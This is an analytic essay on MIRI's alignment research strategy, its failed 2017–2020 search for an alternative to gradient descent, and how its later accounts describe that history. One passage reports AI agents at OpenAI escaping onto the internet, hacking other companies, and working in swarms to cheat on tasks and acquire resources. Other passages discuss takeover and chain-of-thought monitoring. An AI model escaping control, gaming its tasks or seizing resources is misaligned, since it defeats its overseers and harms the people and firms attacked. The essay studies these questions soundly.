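Readers can't follow those two rows any further, because a researcher, Scott Garrabrant, had reorganised the categories by the time MIRI (2018) published its review of 2017 that November. Most of the machine learning agenda now belonged to a category called "robust delegation", which scored 4 for 2017 against a prediction of 1. MIRI attributed that score chiefly to progress on how a system can trust its successors and to clearer thinking about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable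 once someone optimises for it. The score doesn't show how the machine learning problems fared, but MIRI wrote in the text that it had reduced its work on them because they seemed "less obviously tractable" than its other research. It added that the researchers on the agenda had left for other projects, on good terms, and that their departure was the main reason its spending differed from its budget.

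The review also appears to misstate an earlier prediction. It gives 3 as the 2016 prediction for the category that replaced logical uncertainty and naturalised induction, but Soares's published prediction was 5. This makes a result that only met expectations look as if it exceeded them.

### A search for something other than gradient descent

In April 2017, MIRI announced that it would explore new research directions and keep the work private until at least late that year. It was recruiting software engineers to test "AI safety ideas related to machine learning". An outsider could easily have concluded that MIRI was turning to deep learning.

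In December, MIRI (2017) explained its reasoning more fully by working backwards from a good outcome. The developers of the first AGI would need to know which problems each part of their system was solving and why the parts were safe in combination. MIRI did not expect developers to gain this understanding of most kinds of AI afterwards without "long, multi-year delays". Leading developers would therefore have to start with an approach that was easy to understand and align, and MIRI directed its research at helping them find one.

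This explains how MIRI could think neural networks were more likely to succeed and still not work on them. If the most likely route to AGI leads to disaster, finding a different route may be more useful than improving that one. But the plan depended on MIRI finding an alternative and developers adopting it, and shorter timelines left less time for both. In the October 2016 session, MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, had said he expected the leading AI teams to eagerly adopt a real breakthrough in alignment, because most of them cared about safety and MIRI was on good terms with many.

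MIRI (2018) described the new research in a November 2018 post under Soares's name. "We are not particularly focused on deep neural networks ourselves", he wrote. One aim was to find new foundations for optimisation "as an alternative to gradient-descent-style machine learning". Optimisation means searching for whatever scores best by some measure, and gradient descent is one way to do it. Soares wanted a method that would apply as widely as gradient descent but that people could understand and direct. He wasn't trying to match machine learning on speed or cost, and he warned that the new algorithms would not be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic.

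Soares's stated reason was that people could not see inside such systems well enough. He thought that even if other researchers' work on making existing networks more robust went very well, an AGI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice".

He illustrated the danger with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced people who pursue things that were only correlated with spreading genes. They eat ice cream, and they use birth control, which directly defeats the standard by which evolution selected them. He argued that gradient descent could likewise select a system for one goal but produce one that pursues another. This argument applies even if neural networks work well, and such a mismatch matters more the better they work.

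In a footnote, Soares allowed that the descendants of deep learning might offer the easiest path to an AGI that people could align, as well as to one that they couldn't. He also wrote that if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the value of MIRI's research would have to come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. MIRI had thus considered the case in which its search for an alternative to deep learning would help least, and by then it had also cut back the agenda it had written for that case.

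According to Soares, Benya Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the new research about three years earlier, which puts it in late 2015, probably before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. MIRI therefore had the idea before the shorter timelines of 2017, though these may have made the search more urgent. MIRI raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its total for 2016, and planned to hire about ten more research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. It could have afforded more work on neural networks if it had thought the work worthwhile and found people to do it.

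### Deconfusion and non-disclosure

Soares called the purpose of all this research "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. At ten, he was confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of the equation "eight plus infinity equals infinity". By twenty, he had learned the concepts mathematicians had developed for such questions and was no longer confused. He thought people were similarly confused about optimisation and goals, and that they could not reliably give an AI a goal until they resolved this confusion.

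On this view, logical induction was a success even though no machine learning engineer had a use for it, because it gave a satisfactory theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a group has become less confused. Soares acknowledged that for the moment the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said in the same post that she thought MIRI was working directly on the critical problem, but that without the idea of deconfusion she would find most of its efforts "inane".

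MIRI also announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. This extended the privacy it had introduced in 2017 for its exploratory work.

The main worry was that alignment research might help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared MIRI's possible results to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number, which makes a computer's calculations more trustworthy but no faster. He thought MIRI should publish results like that widely. Probability theory can't sort photographs by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning, and similar results might speed up AI in ways nobody could predict. Soares did not know which kind MIRI would produce. He conceded that the danger was smaller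 if deep learning was about to produce AGI anyway, but he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

He also had practical reasons. Researchers said they thought more freely in private because they didn't have to consider in advance whether an idea was dangerous. Writing for outsiders took time, and he doubted other researchers would get much from half-formed thoughts.

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less critical feedback from other scientists and find it harder to recruit people, and donors would have less evidence to judge its work by. An engineering company that keeps its research secret can still show people a working product, but MIRI was aiming at understanding and did not expect to have practical demonstrations soon.

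## What does MIRI concede in its later accounts?

MIRI has admitted that the research it began in 2017 failed, and people at MIRI have admitted that Yudkowsky underestimated neural networks. But MIRI does not admit in its 2024 updates or in the history on its website that it should have worked on neural networks sooner.

MIRI can concede that its own research failed without conceding that it turned to deep learning too late. To concede that it was late, it would have to accept that the evidence for deep learning was strong enough earlier, and that its staff could have done something useful about it. People at MIRI have accepted part of the claim about the evidence, but MIRI's statements give little support to the claim about its staff.

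### The failure announced in December 2020

In December 2019, MIRI was still reporting "steady progress" on the research it had begun in 2017, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. Soares had been most excited about the attempt to find foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent. A year later, in MIRI (2020), he wrote that this attempt had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

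This concession, the plainest in any of MIRI's accounts, concerns MIRI's largest project. Soares did not blame outsiders or a lack of money, but he did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried out the work badly, because the problem was inherently hard, or because the underlying theory was flawed.

The explanations have different implications for MIRI's strategy. If MIRI carried out the work badly, the project may still have been a sound choice, and another team might succeed at it. If the problem was too hard, the choice was a mistake only if MIRI could have known that in 2017. A flaw in the theory would count most against the strategy, because the theory was MIRI's reason for expecting to find a method that people could understand. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory, and some of them stayed on to try to rescue the project. Outsiders can't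 tell which explanation is right, since MIRI kept most of the research private.

Soares was more definite about why he and Yudkowsky had stopped. He wrote that alignment researchers were working under a deadline, and that MIRI was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. Progress in deep learning had helped shorten MIRI's timelines in 2017, so it contributed indirectly to the decision. But MIRI did not mention GPT-3, which OpenAI had published seven months earlier. MIRI connected the decision with the pandemic, when many of its researchers had moved to rural areas to live and work together. They felt they were getting feedback faster and changing direction more often, and MIRI called the move away from the 2017 research the biggest of these changes.

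The failure did not lead MIRI to take up safety research on neural networks. Its research leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most other people's alignment proposals and expected their next projects to look unlike the work popular elsewhere. Soares still hoped for projects that would give the first AGI systems "alignable foundations". MIRI listed three possible plans: housing a range of approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or reusing ideas from the 2017 research. None specifically involved neural networks, although the first could have included them.

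One MIRI researcher, Evan Hubinger, was already studying ways to align such systems. He thought his biggest project of 2020 was probably a survey of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, which covered the leading ideas in prosaic alignment. He assessed whether each proposal would make a system safe and whether the result could compete with less safe systems. MIRI included the survey in its list of the year's public research but named two pieces of theory as the most interesting. One was infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner has considered. MIRI also warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so the list is weak evidence of how it divided its time.

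When some readers thought MIRI was also giving up on agent foundations, a staff member explained in an online discussion that it was cutting back only the research it had begun in 2017. The admission of failure therefore doesn't cover the mathematical work that was MIRI's main focus from 2013 until 2017.

### A lost bet on neural networks

In an online discussion around December 2021, a critic argued that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost just as heavily. Someone from MIRI replied that this was true in two ways.

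The first concession was that, before the deep learning revolution, Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to be very important. He had thought that AI would reach milestones such as mastering Go through methods other than neural networks or the hand-written logical rules of older AI research.

Yudkowsky's writing at the time fits this description. In a 2008 blog post, he mocked people who still presented neural networks as a revolutionary idea after thirty years of marketing. He also thought that systems of hand-written rules would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon.

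This is a real concession about forecasting, but the reply gives no date for Yudkowsky's change of mind, so it isn't clear which years the concession covers. If the revolution began with AlexNet in 2012, he was wrong before the period in dispute, along with most computer vision researchers. But he may have expected something other than deep learning to master Go until shortly before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

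MIRI's second loss was in its research. It believed that nobody could align AI built with the deep learning methods of the time, so it had looked for other ways to build AI that people could align. It had expected this to probably fail but thought it was worth trying. On this account, MIRI made a reasonable bet and lost, which is not an admission of a mistake. Whether the bet was in fact reasonable is a separate question.

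The same person said it would have mattered more if MIRI had been wrong in predicting that deep learning would be too opaque to align. MIRI was as pessimistic as ever on that point, and if the critic thought it had greatly underestimated people's chances of aligning neural networks, the critic would have to explain why.

But the MIRI side also allowed that, with enough time, people could probably learn to align neural networks reliably. It doubted whether they could do so before AGI arrived, or in the few years afterwards when somebody might use it to cause a catastrophe. If researchers lack time, the date they began matters more, because an earlier start would have given them more of it. MIRI could answer that a few extra years of work by a small team would not have been nearly enough, but that judgement about the size of the problem needs its own argument.

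In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky admitted to a later error. He recalled saying that adding more layers to transformers would not be enough to reach AGI. GPT-4 had gone beyond the point where he expected that approach to stop, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong. Researchers introduced the transformer only in June 2017, so he must have held this view after MIRI's April 2017 announcement that it was giving more weight to AI resembling current machine learning. The two positions are compatible, because someone can think that neural networks have become more likely to lead to AGI and still underestimate one type of network. But the interview shows that Yudkowsky underestimated neural networks after AlexNet as well as before it.

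### What MIRI changed its mind about by 2024

In the January 2024 update, Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive, wrote that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, were "more impressive than some of us expected". The models had made some of MIRI's staff think it more plausible that people could build a dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

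Bourgon's concession is partial. He did not say who was surprised or how much their estimates had changed, and he added that MIRI already had short timelines. The surprise was also in the same direction as the one in April 2017, when AlphaGo had led MIRI to expect fewer conceptual breakthroughs before AGI. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next surprise. Two surprises are too few to establish a bias, but they suggest that some people at MIRI had not raised their estimates enough in 2017.

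Bourgon also acknowledged that researchers, "including at MIRI", had made little progress on alignment compared with what they needed. In the same sentence, Bourgon faulted the wider field for mostly working on topics that had little to do with the central difficulties, or for assuming those difficulties away. MIRI thus admitted that its own work had not succeeded, but did not suggest that other groups had chosen better.

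Bourgon repeated Soares's 2020 verdict on the failed research but left out the explanation that MIRI had been moving too slowly. He also left out the three possible causes Soares had given, which were execution, difficulty and theory. Soares had not said which was to blame, and three years later Bourgon did not say either.

Bourgon's clearest change of mind was about politics. MIRI had long put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. By 2024 it had less hope in a technical solution and more in an agreement, partly because the public and policymakers had been more receptive to its warnings than it expected. Bourgon wrote that MIRI should drop any old belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong, but he never called the timing of its turn to neural networks a mistake.

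MIRI can't easily admit that it turned to deep learning late, because its research never completed the turn. It cut back its machine learning agenda, looked for an alternative to gradient descent, and eventually made policy and communications its priority. Its forecasts moved towards neural networks in 2017, but most of its research did not. The main criticism of MIRI is therefore that it decided more than once against turning to deep learning.

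A footnote to the update helps to explain why its leaders might not regret this. Yudkowsky and Soares believed that humans should not try to align smarter-than-human AI at their current level of ability, and should first find ways to produce more intelligent people who could then work on it. If they are right, an earlier start on neural networks would probably have made little difference. But they held this view in 2024. In 2017 and 2018 they were raising money and hiring engineers for technical research, so it can't have been their reason for choosing one kind of research over another.

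Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, recorded her dissent in another footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted MIRI to hire more people for empirical work. She did not address what MIRI should have done earlier.

MIRI had also given practical help to people working on neural networks. In 2021 and 2022 it helped set up a shared workspace for other groups such as Redwood Research, which runs alignment experiments on trained models, and it often encouraged researchers and engineers to apply there. It evidently saw some value in such work, though it doubted that the work would succeed in time.

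One commenter on the update accused MIRI of a different error. The commenter, who had argued with MIRI since 2011, recalled thinking that it was overconfident about how quickly it could solve both alignment and the problem of building advanced AI. Now, the commenter thought, MIRI was probably too confident that alignment was hard. This criticism would apply even if MIRI had perfectly predicted the success of neural networks. The earlier overconfidence could also help explain why MIRI kept to its own approach for so long, because an organisation that expects to solve the whole problem itself has less reason to study other developers' methods.

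### How the history became shorter

MIRI published another update in December 2024 and describes its past on two pages of its website. In these later accounts, it writes less about individual projects and more about the slow progress of alignment research in general.

| Account | Machine learning agenda of 2016 | Research begun in 2017 | Pace of alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 update | No mention | "Largely failed" | MIRI's own project was too slow |
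| January 2024 update | No mention | Repeats the 2020 verdict | Little progress in the field, "including at MIRI" |
| December 2024 update | No mention | No separate mention | "Far too slowly", at MIRI and elsewhere |
| Research page | No mention | No separate mention | Too slow, at MIRI and elsewhere |
| History page | No mention | MIRI "tried exploring" it | Slow, at MIRI and elsewhere |

In 2020, Soares described the failure of a particular MIRI project. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research "both at MIRI and in the larger field" had gone too slowly to prevent disaster. MIRI's *Research* page gives the same explanation for its move into policy. Both later accounts admit that MIRI fell short, but neither mentions that its main research project from 2017 to 2020 had failed, or that MIRI had been trying to replace the method other developers were using.

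MIRI makes its broadest admission on its history page, where it writes that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". It also promises to use the lessons it has learned but doesn't list them. The page's entry for 2017 says that trends in AI funding and progress had made the leadership more concerned about AGI arriving soon, and that MIRI then explored "engineering-heavy" research. Bourgon used the same description in January 2024. Neither account explains that the engineers were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, so a reader could easily mistake the 2017 programme for a turn to deep learning. Of the five accounts, only the December 2020 update makes the programme's purpose clear.

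All five later accounts omit the 2016 machine learning agenda, even though it was MIRI's one programme designed for AI built with something like deep learning. The omission makes MIRI appear to have gone straight from mathematics to engineering. Including the agenda would have helped MIRI show that it took deep learning seriously two months after AlphaGo, but it would also have led readers to ask why the work stopped so soon.

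### The book and the 2025 fundraiser

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that smarter-than-human AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book is largely about neural networks, which they describe as grown rather than crafted. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews events since the book's publication and considers how well its predictions have held up. Because those predictions date from 2025, the review can't settle whether Yudkowsky or MIRI responded well to deep learning ten years earlier.

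That earlier period did come up during MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025, its first in six years. In an online discussion, a potential donor asked MIRI which past projects had been great successes and which had been failures it still considered justifiable. An employee, stressing that this was a personal opinion, counted the agent foundations research and the book as successes. The employee also said that an ambitious research push had produced essentially nothing but had been the right bet.

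The employee dated this push to 2020 and 2021. MIRI's own updates date its large research push to 2017 to 2020, and describe 2021 and 2022 as years spent looking for a new plan. The employee may have misremembered the dates or had a different project in mind. Either way, the employee admits that a project failed, but doesn't suggest that work on neural networks would have been a better use of the time.

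Another critic in the same discussion asked when and why Yudkowsky had changed his mind about deep learning. The critic said that the technology had changed completely since the 2000s while Yudkowsky's conclusions about the danger had stayed the same. The employee answered that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI. Some of his guesses had been wrong, the employee said, but the choice between neural networks and other methods had never been central to his argument.

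This concedes less than MIRI's side had conceded in 2021. Someone who expected methods other than neural networks to master Go was not agnostic about which methods would make progress. Yudkowsky could still have been agnostic about which would lead to AGI, and his argument that AGI would be dangerous may not depend on the answer. But the answer did partly affect which research MIRI should have spent its money on, because an organisation trying to influence how people build AGI needs to know which methods they are likely to use and how long it has to offer them a better one.

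The critic's account was also unreliable. Citing a Facebook conversation from memory, the critic had written that Yudkowsky still favoured symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules, over deep learning in about 2015 or 2016. In January 2026, after finding the old comments, the critic added a correction saying that the recollection was wrong in important details and should be treated as unreliable.

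## Does MIRI's defence of its bet hold up?

MIRI had good reasons to look for a way of building AI that people could understand better than a neural network. Its reasons for doing so little work on neural networks at the same time were weaker, because they rested on a pessimism that hardly anyone had yet tested.

### The argument in premises

From what people at MIRI wrote in 2018 and 2021, the defence goes roughly like this:

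1. Deep networks are too opaque for anyone to align them before AGI arrives, or soon enough afterwards to prevent a catastrophe.
2. MIRI was unlikely to find a method that people could align, but such a method would have been valuable enough to justify the search.
3. Few other people would have searched for one.
4. Therefore MIRI was right to search, even though the search failed.

The failure alone does not refute this defence, since a bet with a 5% chance of success will usually fail. But "worth trying" is too easy a test, because almost any project with a small chance of helping looks worth trying when humanity's survival is at stake. The search also had to be better than whatever else the same people could have done, including safety work on neural networks.

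Some invented numbers show what this comparison depends on. Let c be the probability that AI trained by gradient descent ends in catastrophe, s the probability that MIRI finds a safe alternative in time, and a the probability that the leading developers then adopt it. The search lowers the probability of catastrophe by s × a × c. If the same researchers could have lowered it by r through work on neural networks, the search was the better choice when

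s × a × c > r.

Suppose s is 5% and a is 20%. A pessimist who puts c at 90% will credit the search with 0.9 percentage points. If the pessimist thinks a small team could gain only 0.1 points by working on neural networks, the search is clearly the better choice. An optimist who puts c at 30% will credit the search with 0.3 points, and will reject it if they think the team could have gained 0.5 points on neural networks. Both give the search the same chance of success but disagree about neural networks, so the defence depends mostly on the claim about opacity.

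The formula also includes adoption, a step that the four-line argument skips. Soares warned in 2018 that MIRI's new algorithms would not match machine learning on speed or cost, so developers would have had to replace a method that was working very well with a slower one. Bourgon had expected in 2016 that the leading teams would eagerly adopt a real breakthrough in alignment. That is plausible if they would give up little by adopting it, but MIRI did not expect to offer them such a breakthrough.

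### Were neural networks too opaque to align?

Before 2020, even people who wanted to work on neural networks accepted part of MIRI's case. Christiano named prosaic alignment in a November 2016 essay, which Morgan S revisited in *Prosaic AI alignment* (2026). Christiano wrote that if AGI came without any new ideas about intelligence, "we wouldn't know how to align such an AGI", and that building it might not make the problem any easier. But he concluded that alignment researchers should therefore prioritise this case, whereas MIRI concluded that developers needed a different kind of AI. The lack of a known method couldn't settle which conclusion was right, because so few people had tried to find one.

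Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, was more hopeful. In a 2017 assessment of highly reliable agent design (HRAD), he was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising than HRAD. He mainly had in mind training a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help.

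Dewey did not think the system would need a perfect model of human judgement. He quoted Christiano's argument that a system with even the vaguest understanding of people could guess that they would not approve of being killed. A system that was roughly right would ask its users what they wanted and avoid manipulating them, and could get closer to the right answer from there.

Dewey admitted that his arguments were loose and that researchers had done little work on the idea. He also thought that a system much more powerful than a human might be significantly harder to align if its rules of reasoning were learned. By his account, MIRI thought other alignment research was very unlikely to make up for a lack of progress in HRAD. MIRI's pessimism was reasonable in 2017, but the evidence was too thin to justify that much confidence on either side.

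No single experiment could have refuted MIRI's view, because people at MIRI accepted in 2021 that researchers could probably align neural networks if they had enough time. But some kinds of progress would have made the view less likely. Researchers might have learned to read a trained network well enough to predict its behaviour in untested situations, or found that a correction that worked on weak models kept working on much stronger ones. Evaluators might have become able to catch a model that was hiding what it was doing. In the 2021 discussion, MIRI's side instead asked its critic to describe how existing methods could lead to a very good outcome. That is a fair request to make of an optimist, but it leaves unclear what would change MIRI's mind.

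By 2026, neural networks had turned out to behave better than many people would have expected of such opaque systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who surveyed alignment proposals at MIRI in 2020 and now works at Anthropic, judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned". He would find it hard to choose between trusting the idealised wishes of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, and those of an average person. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, pointed out that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, without causing too much harm, although developers had aligned it only with prosaic methods. So people can train a very capable and mostly cooperative system without being able to interpret its internal workings.

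Yet neither writer thinks alignment is solved. Hubinger, who works for the company whose product he praised, remains very worried about future models. Halberstadt doesn't expect prosaic methods to carry over to a superintelligence that has repeatedly improved itself. He hopes that descendants of today's models will solve alignment before that happens, and that people will have good reason to trust their solution.

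The events of mid-2026 were less encouraging. As Yudkowsky and colleagues recount, AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet, and in July agents began hacking other companies. Swarms of them had worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. In an online discussion later that year, one commenter wrote that technical AI safety had become surprisingly good and that events had vindicated Amodei and Christiano's outlook. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, called the first claim bizarre after the hacking incidents. The commenter replied that the incidents revealed a real problem with current AI, and probably with the culture of parts of the companies, but that some lines of research were still fruitful.

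These incidents partly fit a prediction Soares made in 2017. He thought a careful team that failed would most likely either be unable to build AGI or see plainly that its system was misaligned and not know how to fix it in a reasonable time. Developers have seen plenty of misbehaviour, but whether they can fix it in time is still unknown. The incidents could also reflect haste as much as the limits of the technology.

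There has been less progress on reading networks than on training them to behave. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, wants to use a network's learned algorithm to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, even if no test had produced such a failure. In the plan that Winer (2026) describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, researchers would track structure as training adds it to the model, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. If this worked on a large model, it would be excellent evidence against MIRI's view. But Winer calls it a "hoped-for pipeline" and lists the ingredients it still needs.

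Without such a tool, good behaviour so far is weak evidence of how more powerful systems will behave. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising very capable AI, sketched a plan in 2026 that required each new generation of AI not to take over. Ngo objected that developers have no reliable signal of how close a system is to taking over, so they could believe the plan was working until it failed. Another researcher thought that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, but that people might not know beforehand whether they would.

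MIRI still expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). Nothing that had happened by 2026 refutes this. But anyone who thought in 2017 that opaque systems would be unmanageable well before they could do original mathematics should now be less confident.

### How likely was a better method?

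Dewey also estimated a roughly 25% chance that MIRI's own approach, HRAD, would apply to early advanced AI. Because few AI researchers supported the work, he gave only about a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help developers, even if little other alignment research took place. After allowing for the research he preferred, he lowered this estimate to about 10%, the figure he thought should guide decisions.

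Dewey's main reason for doubting the value of MIRI's work was that he could find no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The best-known such description is AIXI, a formula for an agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired them, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed for its work. A large part of his remaining confidence in that work came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of the time. In April of that year, MIRI itself had raised its estimate of the chance that the two would look alike.

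Soares replied that AIXI had had limited influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose basic theory had proved useful to engineers. He also compared the mistakes he feared to a choice programmers made in the early 1970s, when they had the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, this was still a major source of security flaws. Soares thought that a small mistake early in the design of an AGI could likewise make it extremely hard to align, and that better theory would help people avoid such mistakes.

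Dewey then asked which failures the research would prevent. MIRI's side answered that there usually wasn't a simple link between one research problem and one kind of failure, because a better understanding of reasoning should help with many failures. Basic science often works like this, but the answer gave Dewey little he could check.

The same disagreement came up again in 2026. One commenter suspected that intelligence was too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo, who by then worked on agent foundations himself, answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and about life before Darwin. But somebody did find a theory in both of those cases, so they are weak evidence of how often such searches succeed. An early contributor to agent foundations called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI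 that companies are building.

None of these judgements directly covers the research MIRI began in 2017. Dewey assessed HRAD more than a year before MIRI announced that it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent. MIRI's secrecy later kept outsiders from making a similar estimate for that search. MIRI's statement that it had expected the search to fail dates from 2021, after the search had failed. The claim that success was unlikely but possible is still easy to believe because it is so modest.

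Shorter timelines lowered the value of both MIRI's search and work on neural networks. MIRI could still have preferred the search if it thought work on neural networks was even more hopeless, but it can't treat shorter timelines as a reason to reject only the work on neural networks.

### Would anyone else have tried?

MIRI's best-supported claim is that few others would have done this work. Dewey thought that AI researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect HRAD than other alignment research. This was one reason he wanted some of it to continue, although he gave it only a 10% chance of being very helpful.

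A donor who reviewed AI safety charities at the end of 2017 had thought MIRI's 2016 move towards machine learning was a mistake, but found from its publications that it had changed direction less than it had announced. Most of the work was still agent foundations, which the reviewer thought few people outside MIRI would produce, even among those worried about advanced AI. At least one well-informed outsider was therefore making the argument from neglect at the time, so MIRI did not invent it after its research failed.

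The reviewer also believed that progress had to come from persuading AI researchers, and Dewey had found few who were persuaded by HRAD. People may neglect a subject because they haven't noticed it or because they have looked at it and think it won't work. Some people had looked at MIRI's papers, because Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers about them. Dewey allowed that MIRI's unusual style and its position outside universities might explain part of their reaction. He thought professional philosophers had underrated MIRI's work on decision theory for similar reasons. But he doubted that this was the whole explanation.

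Safety work on neural networks was neglected too, especially before 2016. By 2017 OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI all had people working on making learning systems safe, so the case for MIRI doing something different was stronger than in 2014. MIRI's general aim now looks less eccentric. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, wants to define safety properties in advance and invent mechanisms that guarantee them, instead of finding failures by testing.

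### A plan that "failed gracefully"

Ngo entered these arguments in 2026, when he published a history of the alignment field that criticised Open Philanthropy for giving MIRI so little money. Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who had argued with MIRI about its plans since 2004, objected that Ngo was too lenient towards MIRI. He wrote that MIRI had planned for years to use a small team, with potentially just one philosopher, to build a self-improving "Friendly AI", its early term for a superintelligence with humane goals. He thought this was a bad strategy and that a larger grant in 2016 would have funded it.

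Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. He also argued that the plan "failed gracefully" in any case. MIRI's first step was to solve agent foundations, and because it never did, it never built anything dangerous. If it had succeeded, it would have understood agency far better and could have rethought the rest of the plan.

Wei Dai replied that the plan dated from around 2013 and that he could find no clear retraction until much later. Some time after 2016, a former MIRI researcher had also told him that MIRI wanted recruits for a serious effort towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited system for particular tasks, though he didn't think this affected his point much.

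The record gives each of them some support. MIRI's 2013 bylaws allowed it to build a smarter-than-human AI itself "as necessary", but its director at the time, Luke Muehlhauser, hoped this would not be necessary. Ngo later moved towards Wei Dai's account, writing in the next essay of his series, *What just happened?* (2026), that, as he understood it, MIRI had used the supposed infeasibility of aligning neural networks to justify trying to build AGI itself.

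Ngo is probably right that MIRI's failure did little harm beyond the loss of the money and years of work that went into the research. But Wei Dai's objection also applies if the research had succeeded. A small team working in secret would then have had a powerful new way to build AI, and might have misjudged how to use it. The expected-value defence treats this case as a win, but a complete calculation would also account for the chance that a breakthrough at MIRI led to disaster.

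### Would an earlier turn have helped?

Ngo disputes the assumption, made so far in this comparison, that work on neural networks would have made AI safer. He argues that the alignment researchers who did take up deep learning mainly helped to speed up AI.

Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's rankings and which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Christiano and others worked on it as a first step towards ways of supervising more capable systems. Ngo says that the later steps mostly never came, and that ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into the field. He also reports that Amodei led the work to scale up GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and helped start its first large language model in 2020.

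Christiano has defended the work on RLHF. As Ngo quotes him, he thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have caused problems later, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

Ngo finds neither argument convincing. He points out that OpenAI's raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 that was more than a hundred times larger and, he says, had already had supervised training. Beth Barnes, another researcher, told him that this comparison probably overstates the benefit of RLHF, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please its raters. More broadly, Ngo replies that work done earlier usually lets people do more later. He thinks safety researchers found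 a reason to speed up one ingredient of AI after another, each time assuming that some other ingredient would hold progress back.

A commenter on Ngo's history offered the less damning explanation that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. If so, it isn't clear that the researchers had a better option. Starting earlier might not have helped either, because more people might have produced the same lopsided progress sooner.

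Ngo's evidence comes mostly from companies with enormous computing power. MIRI was far too small to train anything like GPT-3, so turning to deep learning earlier would probably have done little to speed up AI, though it might not have done much for safety either. The effect would have depended on the work MIRI chose, since a few people trying to understand small networks would have been less useful to a company than a few people improving RLHF.

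Ngo also thinks both sides overlooked the option of developing a deeper theory of intelligence and using it to align the neural networks that other people build. He believes MIRI and Christiano both saw such a theory as mainly useful for building an aligned AGI from scratch. MIRI came closest to this option with its 2016 machine learning agenda, to which it gave partial attention for about a year.

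The danger of speeding up AI only partly supports MIRI's defence. The reason Soares gave in 2018 for not focusing on neural networks was that they were too opaque. An alternative as widely applicable as gradient descent would also have been a new way to build AGI, which is partly why MIRI kept its results private. Ngo has acknowledged that he still needs to explain why theory should help alignment more than capabilities.

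### How much of the defence survives

The defence works better for the alignment field as a whole than for MIRI's own choices. Dewey was sceptical of HRAD but thought MIRI's size in 2017 was about right for pursuing it. By the same reasoning, a field in which several groups were studying neural networks could reasonably include one small group looking for something else, even if that group was unlikely to succeed.

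But MIRI was planning to grow, mostly by hiring for the new programme, while it cut back the agenda it had written for AI that resembled deep learning. It later employed Hubinger, who studied such systems, but he was an exception. To justify that allocation, MIRI needed good grounds for thinking that a few more people working on neural networks would achieve almost nothing, and in 2017 nobody had enough experience to know that. It was not enough that the networks might be too opaque to align in time. Soares himself recognised in 2018 that deep learning might already be close to AGI. Assigning a few researchers to work directly on neural networks would have helped MIRI prepare for that case and taken few of its staff.

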